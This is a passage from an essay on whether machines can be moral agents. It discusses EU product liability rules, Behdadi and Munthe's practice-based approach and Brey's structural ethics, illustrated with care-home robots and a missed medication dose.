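An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. If a reminder robot failed to report a dangerous refusal, the court would apply the same standard to all three robots, without having to decide whether the robot reasoned about ethics or looked up an answer. The robot itself could not be liable.

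This weakens Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' claim that existing rules can be expected to work only for implicit agents. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. A company also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. Withdrawing a guarantee could make some difference, because a company's promises may affect what people can reasonably expect, but it would not make a defect count as the robot's own bad decision.

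How the machine works still matters as evidence. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. They can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, so a patient's family could win without being able to explain how a neural network works.

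The directive does not cover every claim. If a nurse ignored an alert, or the manager used a robot for a task its makers had warned against, the family might have to sue the care home for negligence under national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault in such cases. It announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

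Liability depends on whether a product's outputs and effects meet a standard, and computation and development records help to show whether they do. The law does not need to classify the machine as a moral agent. But a family that has received compensation may still want to know whether anyone did wrong.

### Which practices should machines join?

Behdadi and Munthe want philosophers to ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, rather than which conditions make a machine a moral agent. They think people could answer the first question without using the term "moral agent".

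The care home has several such practices. Staff explain their decisions when shifts change, use their discretion, apologise for mistakes, and face discipline if they are careless. The manager could let an assistant explain its overnight recommendations without letting it take the blame for them. She would consider how valuable its work is, what harm it could do, and how including it in a practice would affect the staff. If nurses began to say "the assistant decided", she might give it less discretion even if its advice was good.

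Behdadi and Munthe discuss several models for including machines. Sven Nyholm suggests that people could share agency and responsibility with machines they work with. John Sullins compares robots to dogs that people breed and train for particular tasks. Behdadi and Munthe think children may be a better comparison for very advanced machines, because people gradually hold children more responsible as they grow up.

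They also identify a *demarcation problem*. A criterion strict enough to keep machines out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and loosening it to include them may let in machines that don't belong. For example, requiring everyone to explain their decisions fluently could exclude a nurse with a speech disorder and include a language model. The manager could make exceptions for people, but she would need a reason not to extend them to machines.

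When it is unclear whether something is a moral agent, Behdadi and Munthe would rather wrongly include some machines than exclude any real moral agents. This caution makes sense for practices such as listening to an explanation, where a mistake would do little harm. It is less convincing for blame, because people might then blame a machine instead of its makers.

### Moral roles without moral agents

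Brey offers another way to avoid the dispute. His *structural ethics* studies networks of people and things instead of individual agents. Its aims are to explain how a network produces good or bad outcomes, evaluate the network, and recommend improvements. To assess whether security cameras protect people's privacy, for example, an investigator would examine the cameras, the software, the operators, their rules, and the room where they watch the images.

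Brey's moral factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. Suppose a patient is endangered by missing a dose, even though the robot alerted the nurse. The robot was an intentional positive factor, because its makers designed it to prevent missed doses. A loud television that drowned out the alert was an accidental negative factor. A second robot, whose constant needless alerts had led the nurse to ignore alerts, was perhaps another. The manager could move the television and adjust the second robot without asking whether either was a moral agent.

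Brey assigns responsibility only to the people in the network. He thinks this preserves an important difference in how we deal with people and things, since we can redesign a speed bump but can reason with a person. Language-model assistants blur this difference because they also respond to arguments. Brey partly anticipated such machines, and suggested the term "quasi-moral agent" for a machine that can deliberate morally but isn't responsible for its actions.

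Structural ethics is well suited to preventing further accidents, but it still relies on an account of agency. Brey explains why the nurse is responsible and the robot is only a factor by appealing to free will and the capacity to feel. Someone who rejected these requirements could accept his whole analysis of the missed dose and still disagree about whom to blame.

Behdadi and Munthe's proposal faces a similar reply. To decide whether a machine should be blamed, the manager has to know what blame is for and what its target must be like. If blame is meant to improve behaviour, it may be enough that the machine changes in response. If it is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve, she has to ask about understanding, control and perhaps feeling. Behdadi and Munthe accept that criteria from the old debate can help answer such questions. Their approach still makes the problem easier, because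 she can answer separately for each practice without needing one definition for them all.

Asking people to volunteer for responsibility does not always avoid the question of whether a machine can deserve blame. Some philosophers suggest closing responsibility gaps by having someone agree in advance to answer for what a machine does. But Behdadi and Munthe point out that if blame depends on what an agent deserves, nobody can take over the blame that another moral agent deserves. A senior nurse could agree to answer for everything a machine assistant does at night, and this would work well if the assistant is only a tool, but if it could itself deserve blame, her agreement would not remove that blame.
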